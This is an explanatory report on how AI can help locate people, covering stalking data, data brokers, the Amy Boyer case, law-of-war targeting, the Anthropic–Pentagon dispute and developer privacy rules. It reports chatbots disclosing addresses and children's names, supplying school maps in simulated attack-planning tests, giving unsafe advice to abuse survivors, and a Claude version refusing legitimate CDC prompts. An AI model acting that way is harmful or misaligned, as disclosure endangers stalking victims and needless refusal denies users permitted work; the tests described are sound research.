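Suppose Irena lives in peacetime and has left a violent husband. He knows her face, her car and her sister's name, and he doesn't need a model to link her anonymous account to her, because he recognises the cat in the pictures. He lacks only her new address, or one place she goes every week. A guess accurate to a kilometre may be enough, because he can drive around the area until he sees her car.

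An officer working through a staff list can give up on Irena and try the next engineer, but her husband is looking only for her and will start again if she moves. About one in seven stalking victims relocate, and 11% of cases last five years or more, according to SPARC's *General Stalking Infographic* (2022), which uses US survey data. Moving protects a victim only until something reveals the new location, such as a photo of snow taken from the kitchen window.

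GeoSpy, an AI tool that works out where photographs were taken, was open to the public for months, and some users asked for help with stalking specific women, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Slashdot's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (Or Stalkers) Can Use*. The report shows demand for this use, but not that anyone found a woman with the tool.

AI probably helps a stalker less while he still has access to the victim's car or phone, because a hidden tracker gives a live position that no model can infer from old posts. Once the victim has left with a new phone, he has to work from whatever she and the people around her reveal.

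### How common stalking is

The US figures for a single year come from a 2019 survey of about 105,000 people and are reprinted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Office on Violence Against Women’s Grant Funds Used to Address Stalking* (2022). The survey counted repeated unwanted behaviour that caused fear or substantial distress, or would have frightened a reasonable person. The lifetime figures come from a 2023–24 survey by the CDC, the US public health agency, summarised in VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025). The latest estimate for England and Wales is in ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026).

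| Population | Period | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, aged 16 and over | One year (2019 survey) | 3.4 million | 1.3% |
| England and Wales, aged 16 and over | Year to March 2025 | 1.4 million | 2.9% |
| US women | Lifetime | 28.8 million | 22.5% |
| US men | Lifetime | 11.9 million | 9.7% |

The surveys used different questions, so the table doesn't show that stalking is twice as common in England and Wales as in the United States.

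In the 2019 survey, 67% of victims knew their stalker. A quarter named a current or former partner, and 18% named a stranger. The survey also shows how stalkers kept up with their victims:

- About 955,000 victims said the stalker had pestered friends or family for information about them.
- About 874,000 said the stalker had monitored them on social media.
- About 394,000 said the stalker had tracked them with an electronic device or app. They made up 14% of the victims of stalking with technology.

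AI could make the first two easier. A friend who gets a strange call about the victim can refuse to answer and warn her, but a chatbot search gives her no warning.

Evidence about violence is harder to interpret. CDC's *About Stalking* reports that 69% of female victims and 80% of male victims had received threats of physical harm from a stalker. In the 2019 survey, 67% of people who experienced both physical and technological stalking feared that the stalker would kill or hurt them, compared with 30% of those who experienced only technological stalking. A stalker who turns up in person is more frightening, and needs to know where to go. But victims of both kinds were also about twice as likely to be stalked by a current or former partner, which could explain much of the difference.

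The Congressional Research Service's *Stalking Concerns Raised by Bluetooth Tracking Technologies* describes a well-established connection between stalking and domestic violence, and reports that studies have found high rates of tracking by abusers. This overlap doesn't show how many attacks would have failed if the attacker had not known where the victim was.

### Where the addresses come from

In the United States, a stalker can often buy a victim's address from a data broker instead of having to infer it. People-search companies copy public records such as property and court files, link them to named people and put the results online. In *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) compares this with searching paper records, which requires knowing roughly where the victim lives, visiting a government office and perhaps waiting. The broker's customer needs only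 a name and perhaps an approximate age, and pays a few dollars or less, usually without a serious background check.

Sherman argues that chatbot companies can add to the harm. Their chatbots can give out a person's address, as Grok did in a test by the technology site Futurism, or show the user where to look. The companies can also lobby to preserve the right to scrape public records, on which the brokers' business depends.

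Sherman tried the first two on a small scale. Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all declined to provide "someone's home address", but this is a very weak test because he didn't name anyone, so they had no address to give. When he asked where else he might look, Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT described types of records and services, and listed particular brokers only when he asked for them.

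The extra harm from such directions is probably small, since an ordinary search engine also leads to these sites. A chatbot does more of the searching for a stalker or attacker if it reads the sites, discards other people with the same name and returns one current address. Lobbying, Sherman's third way, is the least direct. AI companies want to scrape public information mainly to train models, and a law could in principle allow that while banning the sale of home addresses. Sherman expects companies to improve on the first two but not on lobbying, because scraping is central to their business.

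A chatbot can also expose people who have published nothing. In September 2026, a mother in Utah posted a video of herself singing in a car with her daughter, without giving the girl's name. Meta AI suggested asking who the child was. When the mother accepted, it named both her daughters and later gave their ages, seemingly by combining years of posts by grandparents and other relatives. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the mother's own account, supported by screenshots. A stranger who couldn't see the relatives' posts might have learned less, but a woman in hiding would still have less control over what her relatives post than over her own account.

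Lone attackers who choose a public figure often start with less information than a former husband stalking his ex-wife, because they have never met the target. Sherman says that people who want to harm or even kill public servants have used data broker sites to find them. A politician's office and public events are already easy to find, but the broker also supplies the address of the home, where there may be no guards and the family may be present.

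Other attackers target a place. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* describes a test in which researchers posed as troubled teenagers and gradually steered the conversation towards planning an attack. ChatGPT provided maps of a high school campus, and only Claude consistently refused to help. The conversations were simulated, and a campus map doesn't show where a particular pupil is, but it may be enough for an attacker who already knows which school the victim attends.

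### What Docusearch sold

*Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (Dalianis, 2003) is the New Hampshire Supreme Court's opinion on the 1999 killing of Amy Boyer. Neither side disputed that Liam Youens ordered information about her from Docusearch, an online investigation service, over about six weeks.

| Order placed, 1999 | Information | Fee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
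| 29 July | Date of birth | $20 | Dates for several other women called Amy Boyer |
| 30 July | Social Security number | $45 | Supplied on 2 August |
| 3 August | Employer | $109 | Failed, fee refunded |
| 20 August | Employer, second attempt | $109 | Work address supplied on 8 September |
| 6 September | Home address | $30 | Supplied on 7 September |

On 15 October, Youens drove to Boyer's workplace, shot her dead as she left, and killed himself. After the refund, he had paid $204.

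Boyer's work address seems to have mattered most, since her stalker killed her there. He had already given Docusearch a home address for her in July. A subcontractor got the work address from Boyer herself, not from a database, by phoning her and lying about who was calling and why.

A chatbot limited to web search would have found Boyer's employer only if someone had published it. Employers and employees now often publish this information, as with Irena's staff page. Even the profiling agent that Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested started with each person's main affiliation. Youens took more than a month to buy that information about Boyer.

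During that delay, Docusearch had some chances to ask questions. It phoned Youens twice, once for less than a minute. After the killing, police found that Youens ran a website with references to stalking and killing Boyer. It is unclear from the opinion whether Docusearch could have found the site by searching for his name.

### The duty of care, and whether it could reach an AI company

Boyer's mother, Helen Remsburg, sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, which first asked the state's supreme court to settle several questions of state law. The state court therefore ruled on what duties a broker has, but not on whether Docusearch had breached them.

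Private citizens usually have no duty to protect others from criminals, because they can assume that people will obey the law. One exception in New Hampshire is for a person whose own conduct creates "an especial temptation and opportunity" for crime. Dalianis applied this exception to brokers, reasoning that they can foresee the danger because stalkers are known to use investigators to find victims, and stalking can lead to assault or murder. Selling a Social Security number creates a similar risk of identity theft. A broker must therefore take reasonable care when disclosing someone's personal information to a client, especially if it doesn't know the client or the client's purpose.

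The court ruled, however, that a work address the public can readily observe isn't private, so a victim can't sue for intrusion over its sale, even if the investigator lied to get it. The lie could still breach the state's consumer protection law. A victim might have an intrusion claim over a Social Security number if a jury found the way the broker obtained it offensive enough.

The duty of care rests on the danger of handing over the information, whether or not it is secret. If a court applied the same reasoning to a chatbot, the company could not defend itself simply by arguing that the address was already online.

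Parts of the reasoning fit AI companies well, since they can foresee that some users are stalkers and usually don't know who is asking or why. If a user has spent the previous hour telling a chatbot how his wife betrayed him, the conversation may even contain better evidence of his purpose than Docusearch had, and it would be hard to call the danger unforeseeable.

Other parts of the ruling fit AI companies less well. It concerns investigators and brokers who sell a client information about a third person, whereas an AI company sells general access to a model, and most of its users never ask for an address. The company could argue that it is more like a search engine, and in the United States it would probably invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for information that others supply. It is disputed whether that protection covers answers the model composes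 itself. The ruling is also from New Hampshire and doesn't bind other states.

Even if the company had a duty of care, the victim's family would still have to prove that it was careless and that its carelessness led to the attack. The link to the attack would be hard to prove if the attacker could have bought the same address from a broker for a few dollars. The claim looks strongest when a chatbot searches for a named private person and gives out a current address after the user has shown signs of obsession or anger, and weakest when it only explains that property records exist.

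The New Hampshire ruling seems to have changed behaviour even though it didn't decide who was liable. Privacy International's *New Hampshire Supreme Court rules information brokers liable for harms* says the ruling led private investigators to regulate themselves more carefully. The headline overstates the decision, but the entry says only that brokers "may be liable".

### Victims ask for help too

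A woman who thinks her former partner is tracking her may ask a chatbot how he could be doing it. The answer has to include some of the same information that would help a stalker, and a bad answer can put her in danger.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots handle such questions. The team, from New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, chose 193 questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots designed for survivors of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Experts then rated 268 answers, all to questions that showed no sign of coming from an abuser.

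They found fault with 86% of the answers. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee, and the two specialised chatbots did no better overall than the general ones. Answers were often unsafe because they left out a warning, most commonly that gathering evidence can alert the abuser or that changing passwords or settings can provoke him to escalate.

Some of the advice was wrong. The chatbots suggested VPNs, which hide an internet address, to people whose problem was spyware, a hijacked account or harassment. They recommended looking for hidden devices with radio detectors and phone apps that mostly don't work. Three suggested blocking or faking GPS signals, although GPS jamming is illegal in the United States.

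The researchers also surveyed 114 survivors about whether they could act on the advice. Some found the answers "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and others couldn't afford the steps or feared the abuser would retaliate.

These results probably understate what current models can do, because both general models are old and the test allowed one answer per question, without extended reasoning. But the prompts told the general models to put the survivor's safety first, an instruction a frightened person may not think to include.

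If chatbots refused to answer, many survivors would have few other sources of help. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in technology abuse, and the National Domestic Violence Hotline already recommends the chatbot Ruth. But all four chatbots could also help abusers. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions that the researchers had flagged as possibly coming from an abuser, such as a request for spyware that works on a particular phone.

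A survivor also has to consider who might read the conversation. NNEDV's *The Safety Net Survivor’s Guide to AI*, from a US network of domestic violence organisations, warns that most AI tools store what people tell them and sometimes share it. If Irena asks how to leave safely and her husband can open her account, he could read the question and learn that she plans to leave.

### Why nobody has a count

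The 2019 US survey predates today's chatbots, and none of the 12 kinds of stalking behaviour it asked about would show whether a stalker had used an AI model. If a man got an address from a chatbot and then waited outside the house, the survey would record only that he waited. In England and Wales, the ONS has delayed its stalking estimates for the year to March 2026 to check the data.

A rise in police figures wouldn't show that AI was making stalking more common. Forces in England and Wales recorded 143,704 stalking offences in the year to March 2026, about a tenth of the number of people who had reported being stalked in the previous year's survey. The ONS also warns that changes in how police record offences make the figures a poor guide to trends.

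A new survey question would help only a little, because victims rarely know how the stalker found them. A suspect's chat history could show his questions and the model's answers, but investigators would have to look for it, and only 29% of victims in the 2019 survey had gone to the police.

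## Does the law of war permit locating a named person?

The law of war lets armed forces search for a named enemy, and attack that person if he or she is a fighter or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. Nearly all the rules concern the attack, not the search. They are written for an attacker who can check who the target is, weigh the harm to bystanders and call off the strike, and a private person with a chatbot can't do these things.

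### The rules

The main text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It had 175 parties in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. Its core rules on protecting civilians still bind all three as customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states. Governments dispute some of the details.

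- Under Article 48, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives.
- Article 50 treats everyone outside the armed forces as a civilian, and anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian too.
- Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", in the text reproduced by Crimes of War's *Art 51*.
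- Under Article 57, whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must cancel the attack if the target turns out to be protected, or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Article 79 treats journalists as civilians, provided they do nothing that undermines that status.

None of these articles forbids looking for someone. The older Hague Regulations expressly allow armies to gather information about the enemy, and Article 57 requires some searching. Using a model to check whether a general had moved out of a block of flats would help an army meet its duty to verify targets. Outside an armed conflict, though, the law of war gives nobody permission to kill, and ordinary laws on murder, stalking and privacy apply.

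### When a civilian loses protection

No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities, as the ICRC (2006), the International Committee of the Red Cross, pointed out in a background paper. The organisation later published guidance with a three-part test. In the ICRC test, a civilian's act counts only if it meets all three conditions:

1. It is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack.
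2. It causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
3. Its specific purpose is to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

"Directly" means in one step, according to Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities*. Irena's substation may supply a barracks, and the soldiers there would fight less well in the dark. But several steps separate her repairs from any harm to the enemy, so she remains a civilian. The substation could be a lawful target, and an attacker would then have to count her among the civilians at risk, but her job would never justify attacking her at home.

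The guidance doesn't bind states. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts it with the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, under which commanders weigh the circumstances of an act together, including its military importance. This approach gives them more room to treat a civilian as a target.

### Six people an enemy might look for

| Person | Usual status | May the enemy's forces attack them? |
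|---|---|---|
| General | Combatant | Yes, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight |
| Head of state who commands forces | Disputed | Probably, if they really direct operations |
| Civilian minister | Civilian | No, unless they take a direct part |
| Off-duty soldier at home | Combatant | Yes, but harm to family and neighbours counts |
| War reporter | Civilian | No, unless they take a direct part |
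| Civilian who phones in troop positions | Civilian | Yes, while they are helping to direct an attack |

A general can be a lawful target when he isn't fighting, even while he is asleep. Lawyers disagree about whether an army that could safely capture an unarmed general may kill him instead. The ICRC's guidance would limit force to what is actually necessary, while the US military doesn't accept a broad duty to capture rather than kill.

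For heads of state, the disagreement is about whether title or function makes someone a lawful target. A president who approves strikes and gives orders to generals is at the top of the chain of command, while a monarch who is commander-in-chief only on paper contributes nothing to any particular operation. Khamenei held real authority over Iran's forces, so legal objections to killing him are probably stronger when they concern his relatives in the compound, or whether Israel and the United States had the right to start the war. A separate body of law, based on the UN Charter, governs the right to start a war.

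A health minister is plainly a civilian, and voting for a military budget is too remote from the fighting to change that. Defence ministers are harder to classify because in some countries they can give orders to the armed forces. Some lawyers would treat such a minister like a commander, while others would look at whether the minister had approved a specific attack.

An off-duty soldier remains a combatant because combatant status depends on membership of the armed forces. Whether Stanislav Rzhitsky, the former submarine commander killed while jogging in Krasnodar, was a lawful target may depend on whether he still belonged to Russia's armed forces, which nobody could tell from a running log. If he did, Ukrainian forces could lawfully have attacked him in the park. If he had left, he was a civilian, and he probably didn't lose his protection from attack by working on mobilisation, because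 that work built up Russia's general capacity to fight instead of causing a particular harm.

If a reporter's broadcast reveals troop positions and the enemy then shells them, the reporter keeps civilian protection. The broadcast was meant to inform the public, so it fails the third part of the ICRC's test. A reporter who privately sent coordinates to one side's artillery would be treated like the civilian on the phone.

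That caller probably meets all three conditions if the call helps to direct a specific attack. The main disagreement is about whether the caller can still be attacked afterwards. In the ICRC's view, protection returns when the participation ends, so an army could not lawfully look up the caller's address and bomb it a week later. The US manual rejects this "revolving door" for people who take part repeatedly, and would let forces attack them between calls.

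The same test applies to anyone who uses a chatbot to find an officer and sends the location to the opposing army for a strike. They would probably be taking a direct part in hostilities, and could become a lawful target while doing so.

### Why a lawful target doesn't make every request lawful

Suppose someone asks a chatbot where an enemy general is living. The general is a lawful target for the opposing army, but the user may not belong to it. A soldier who kills an enemy within the law of war is immune from prosecution for the killing, but a civilian has no such immunity, and a court could convict them of murder.

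The user also lacks what an army needs to obey Article 57. They have no aircraft to watch the building, no reliable way to estimate who lives next door, and no authority to stop an attack once someone else has the address. The general might have surrendered or moved out since the model's sources were published. Professional forces with these resources still killed the wrong man in Takhar and hit a school in Minab.

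The model can't confirm where an address will go, even if the user says they will pass it to their own army for checking. Some users would do so, and the legal duties would then fall on the commander. But an army able to attack a general usually has analysts who can search for him under its own rules. Publishing the address is worse, because anyone can then act on it, including people with no interest in the war.

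### What US forces have done with commercial models

The best-documented operation against a named leader is the capture of Maduro on 3 January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude in the operation, through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but two sources told Axios the same thing. None of these accounts explains what Claude did. Anthropic declined to comment on any specific operation, according to the Journal's report as carried by To Vima.

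The US military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 war with Iran and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But nobody has publicly linked a commercial model to the search for a particular Iranian leader.

Anthropic's terms probably allowed such a search. The company's policy for military users permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy prohibited two uses, "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Locating a foreign general is neither, as long as a person decides whether to strike.

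These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or enforce the policy through its technology, so it could not have learned from its own systems what Claude did in the Maduro operation.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

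Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label the same day and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

Anthropic argued that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Even under a democratic government, if agencies can lawfully buy people's location data, a shortage of analysts may be protecting those people more than the law does.

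The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. He later said that the company's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a prohibition.

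Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, apparently the Maduro raid. An official told Axios that the question suggested the company might disapprove. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before it imposed the label that the company did not object to that use. The government did not dispute this in court.

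### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. She also found it hard to reconcile Michael's warnings with his 4 March email telling Amodei that the two sides were "very close". He sent it the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

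On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that this law covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. It said Anthropic's lack of a "kill switch" did not settle the matter, because the military would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic's training would shape each one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" requires deception because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage", and that an openly stated restriction is not deceptive.

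The rulings conflict less than the results suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the appeals majority found that the government had responded to the company's refusal of a contract term.

They also seem to differ on how much AI's unpredictability should count against one company. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in that respect than other AI models. If unpredictability were enough to justify the label, the Pentagon could apply it to any AI supplier.

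On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials supported the request, Vincent (2026) reported for the defence news site DefenseScoop. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

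### Who should set the limits?

One argument for leaving these decisions to elected governments is accountability. Voters can remove a president, legislators can withhold money, and courts can try soldiers who break the law. Company executives are not elected and rarely see the secret intelligence behind an operation. The law of war also makes the people who plan and order attacks responsible for verifying targets and limiting civilian harm.

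Supplier restrictions could also cause practical problems. An army that bought software from five suppliers might have to follow five private codes of conduct and learn how they differ during a battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) argues that a critical supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Restrictions can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix the problem.

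One argument for developers' limits is that developers have tested their models and seen how they fail. They can set limits without trying to control the military, just as an engine maker can refuse to certify an engine above a certain temperature without trying to run the air force. Developers can also act before the law catches up with a new capability. In practice, a "lawful" use may be one that the government's own lawyers have approved in secret, and people who don't know that an agency is watching them can't challenge the surveillance in court.

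A supplier's refusal also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, so its limits are easier to justify but less effective. By the end of August, the Pentagon had added Grok and ChatGPT to Gemini on its AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

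Narrow limits that a company states before signing a contract seem defensible, because the customer knows what it is buying. A company that wanted to approve individual operations would take over part of a commander's job without the commander's information or legal duties. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, but Michael's account of the December meeting, if accurate, suggests that Anthropic wanted a say over exceptions.

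The accountability argument applies only to governments that voters and courts can restrain, so it doesn't justify the Chinese and Iranian offices' use of Claude to watch dissidents. It is also weaker when an elected government surveils its own critics, since they are among the people who hold it to account. Anthropic's two prohibitions might not protect those critics either, because a search for one American journalist's home is hardly mass surveillance and involves no autonomous weapon.

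## What do developers forbid, and do their models obey?

OpenAI instructs its models not to give out private people's home addresses, and Anthropic forbids its users to track anyone without consent. Neither company has a clear public rule for someone who uploads a photograph and asks where it was taken. In published tests, one chatbot gave out home addresses freely, many models gave overly precise locations for sensitive photographs, and others refused to answer questions that could hardly have hurt anyone.

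The terms that Anthropic disputed with the Pentagon applied to only one customer. Anyone with an ordinary account, whether a reporter, a stalker or a police officer, is subject to the published rules, which both companies revised in October 2026.

### Rules for users and rules for models

A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a product, and the company can restrict or close the accounts of people who break it. A behaviour specification sets out how the model should answer. OpenAI publishes both. The October 2025 version of its specification, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), makes privacy a "root" rule, meaning neither users nor the businesses that build apps on OpenAI's models can switch it off. OpenAI has revised the document at least twice since then. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the privacy rule, but they refer to small edits without listing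 them.

A user can break a usage policy even when the model does nothing wrong. Suppose Irena's former husband asks a chatbot which trams serve her district. The model should answer, because the question is ordinary and he hasn't said why he's asking. He is still breaking the policy if he plans to use the answer to intimidate her.

The table compares the Model Spec's privacy rule and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) with Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. OpenAI's usage policies have been in force since 20 November, and Anthropic's since 12 November.

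| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Private addresses | The model must not give them out, even if they are online | No collecting non-public contact details without permission |
| Live tracking | No monitoring of private or sensitive information without authorisation | No monitoring of a person's location or movements without consent |
| Consent | Lifts the ban on profiling and monitoring | Lifts the ban on tracking |
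| Public figures | The model may give facts that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm | No separate privacy rule |
| Facial recognition | No databases without consent, no live identification in public places | Banned as a way of tracking people without consent |
| Governments | Approval case by case | Contracts with adjusted limits |

Anthropic has other rules that protect people in wartime. It bans help with violence against individuals, disrupting power grids, and software for aiming weapons. An enemy officer who used Claude to build a file on Irena's colleagues before attacking their substation would break several of these rules, even if every fact in the file were public.

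### Type of information or purpose

The Model Spec's privacy rule depends mainly on what kind of information the user wants. The model should decline to give out private or sensitive details about anyone, even if those details are already online. OpenAI therefore treats an address as private even after someone has published it. This position is close to the US Supreme Court's reasoning about Medico's criminal record, and to contextual integrity.

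Anthropic's rule on finding people depends on the user's purpose. Users may not unmask or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity, or compile files on them, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". A separate clause bans collecting private information, such as "non-public contact details", without permission. It is unclear whether this clause covers a home address that a people-search site sells for a few dollars.

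Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's document is written for models and Anthropic's is written for users, who know their own motives. But it matters in practice, because a model can usually tell that someone wants a home address but not why, so it can follow OpenAI's rule more reliably. That rule also stops someone who wants to return a lost wallet. Anthropic's rule can allow that request, but the model has to rely on the user's explanation.

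Elsewhere, the Model Spec does take the user's purpose into account. If a user reveals that they are planning something illegal, the model should refuse even information that it would give to anyone else. OpenAI's example is that the model should not calculate the volume of a sphere for someone who has just said they are building a bomb. By the same rule, the model may answer a man who asks where a photograph was taken, but it should refuse if he adds that his wife is hiding there from him.

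That rule catches people who volunteer their motives. OpenAI also tells the model never to decide whether to refuse by asking about a user's intent. A data broker might have to ask about intent to meet the duty of care that the New Hampshire court described after Amy Boyer's murder. Asking probably wouldn't stop a determined stalker, who could lie, but some people would reveal a harmful motive or give up. The question might have been useful for photographs, but OpenAI doesn't need it for home addresses, because the model should refuse those requests whatever the answer is.

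### What OpenAI counts as a mistake

OpenAI explains its privacy rule through examples, and it treats needless refusals as mistakes too. If someone in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email, the model should give the office details, and declining because public figures have privacy is a violation. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer to help them reach the mayor through official channels.

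Another example comes close to Irena's situation. A user wants to contact the staff of a company called Acme about a business partnership, and asks for everyone's email, home address, phone number, social security number and credit card details. The model should decline to provide the private details and suggest a better way to start the conversation. OpenAI marks a bare refusal as a violation, and also a reply in which the model sets out to collect staff names online, guess their email addresses and search property records for their homes. So the rule covers assembling a private profile from public information as well as handing over an existing one.

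OpenAI wants the model to behave differently if the user supplies the data. In a third example, someone uploads a directory of former students and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI says the model should make the table, because rearranging information the user already has adds very little risk, and the model should assume the user has the right to share it.

This reasoning conflicts with the argument that analysis is the part of finding people that takes the most work. The user who looked for informants in Syria already had the messages and used Claude to sort them. If hackers stole the power company's payroll, a model that turned it into a list of engineers would save an enemy officer some work. The payroll file might look much like a list of former students.

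OpenAI limits the exception to modest tasks, such as translating, classifying or summarising what the user has provided, and the model may not add or infer missing information. A model that followed the rule might organise the payroll but would not match each engineer to a social media account. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model often lacks the context to judge misuse, and leaves some cases to other precautions, such as monitoring for unusual activity.

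### Old posts, photographs and faces

Anthropic's ban on tracking covers a person's location, movements, online activities, communications and associations. It applies to "analysis of previously collected data" as well as to live monitoring. Someone who used Claude to predict Irena's journeys from last year's shift pattern would break it, even if they never knew where she was at any given moment. So would an intelligence service that used Claude to search an archive of old intercepts, unless it had a contract that allowed this.

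OpenAI's usage policy bans attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" private or sensitive information about people without their authorisation. It is hard to decide when harmless facts become private. Irena's snow picture, her complaint about the fair and her employer's staff page are all public, and none is sensitive. If the test applies to each fact separately, nobody breaks the rule until the last step, when the facts together reveal her street. The word "aggregate" suggests that OpenAI is also concerned about combinations of facts, but no example in the policy settles the question.

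Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy mentions working out where a photograph was taken, and the privacy section of OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't either. Anthropic's rules allow an answer that helps a traveller identify a beach, but prohibit the same answer if it helps someone track a person without their consent. Under OpenAI's rules, the model has to decide whether the location is private information about somebody, which is fairly easy for a photograph of a cathedral but much harder for one of a residential street with nobody in it.

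The rules on faces are clearer but leave gaps. OpenAI bans facial recognition databases built without people's consent and "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". Comparing a single face in an old photograph with someone's profile picture doesn't obviously fall under either ban, so OpenAI would have to rely on its general privacy rule to forbid it. Anthropic treats facial recognition data as private data that users may not collect without permission, and it also prohibits using facial recognition to track people.

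### How Anthropic's rules have changed

Anthropic has restricted the use of its models to track people since at least 2023. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited tracking a person's location, behaviour or communications without consent, but listed this under deceptive content, next to fake reviews and pyramid schemes. A fuller clause, which applied only to businesses, prohibited gathering information on people to track them, target them or report on their identity. Its examples included covert tracking, predictive policing and battlefield management. The current policy bans all these uses for everyone.

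The 2023 policy also let US police use Claude to analyse data to locate missing persons, provided this didn't violate anyone's civil liberties. The current text doesn't include that exception. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that the exceptions for police had made it hard to tell what the company allowed, and presented the new wording as a clarification that changed nothing in substance.

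The current policy is less clear about missing people than the previous one. It allows police forces to use Claude for legal research and analysis, but forbids monitoring people in police investigations and suggesting whom the police should investigate. A missing child can't consent to a search, and read literally, the policy would stop a detective from using Claude to work out the child's movements from old messages. Anthropic probably doesn't intend that, since it said in 2025 that suitable analytical uses remained acceptable, but a cautious police lawyer might still advise against using Claude this way.

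Anthropic's latest revision of its usage policy responds partly to the surveillance cases in its threat report. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and new examples show how they apply now that Claude works for longer without supervision. The current text explicitly prohibits building or improving surveillance tools, which is what users in Iran and Mali did when they got Claude to write software for finding and monitoring people.

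Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, considers the new ban on abusing Claude the least important change for companies that build on Claude, although it got most of the press coverage. The guide gives more weight to the rewritten surveillance rules, because customers and in-house lawyers can now hold a company to their explicit wording. Clearer wording helps against a business that has lawyers and a reputation to protect. The operators in Qom had no such concerns, and users like them will probably pay more attention to what the model refuses to do.

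### Exceptions for governments, police and reporters

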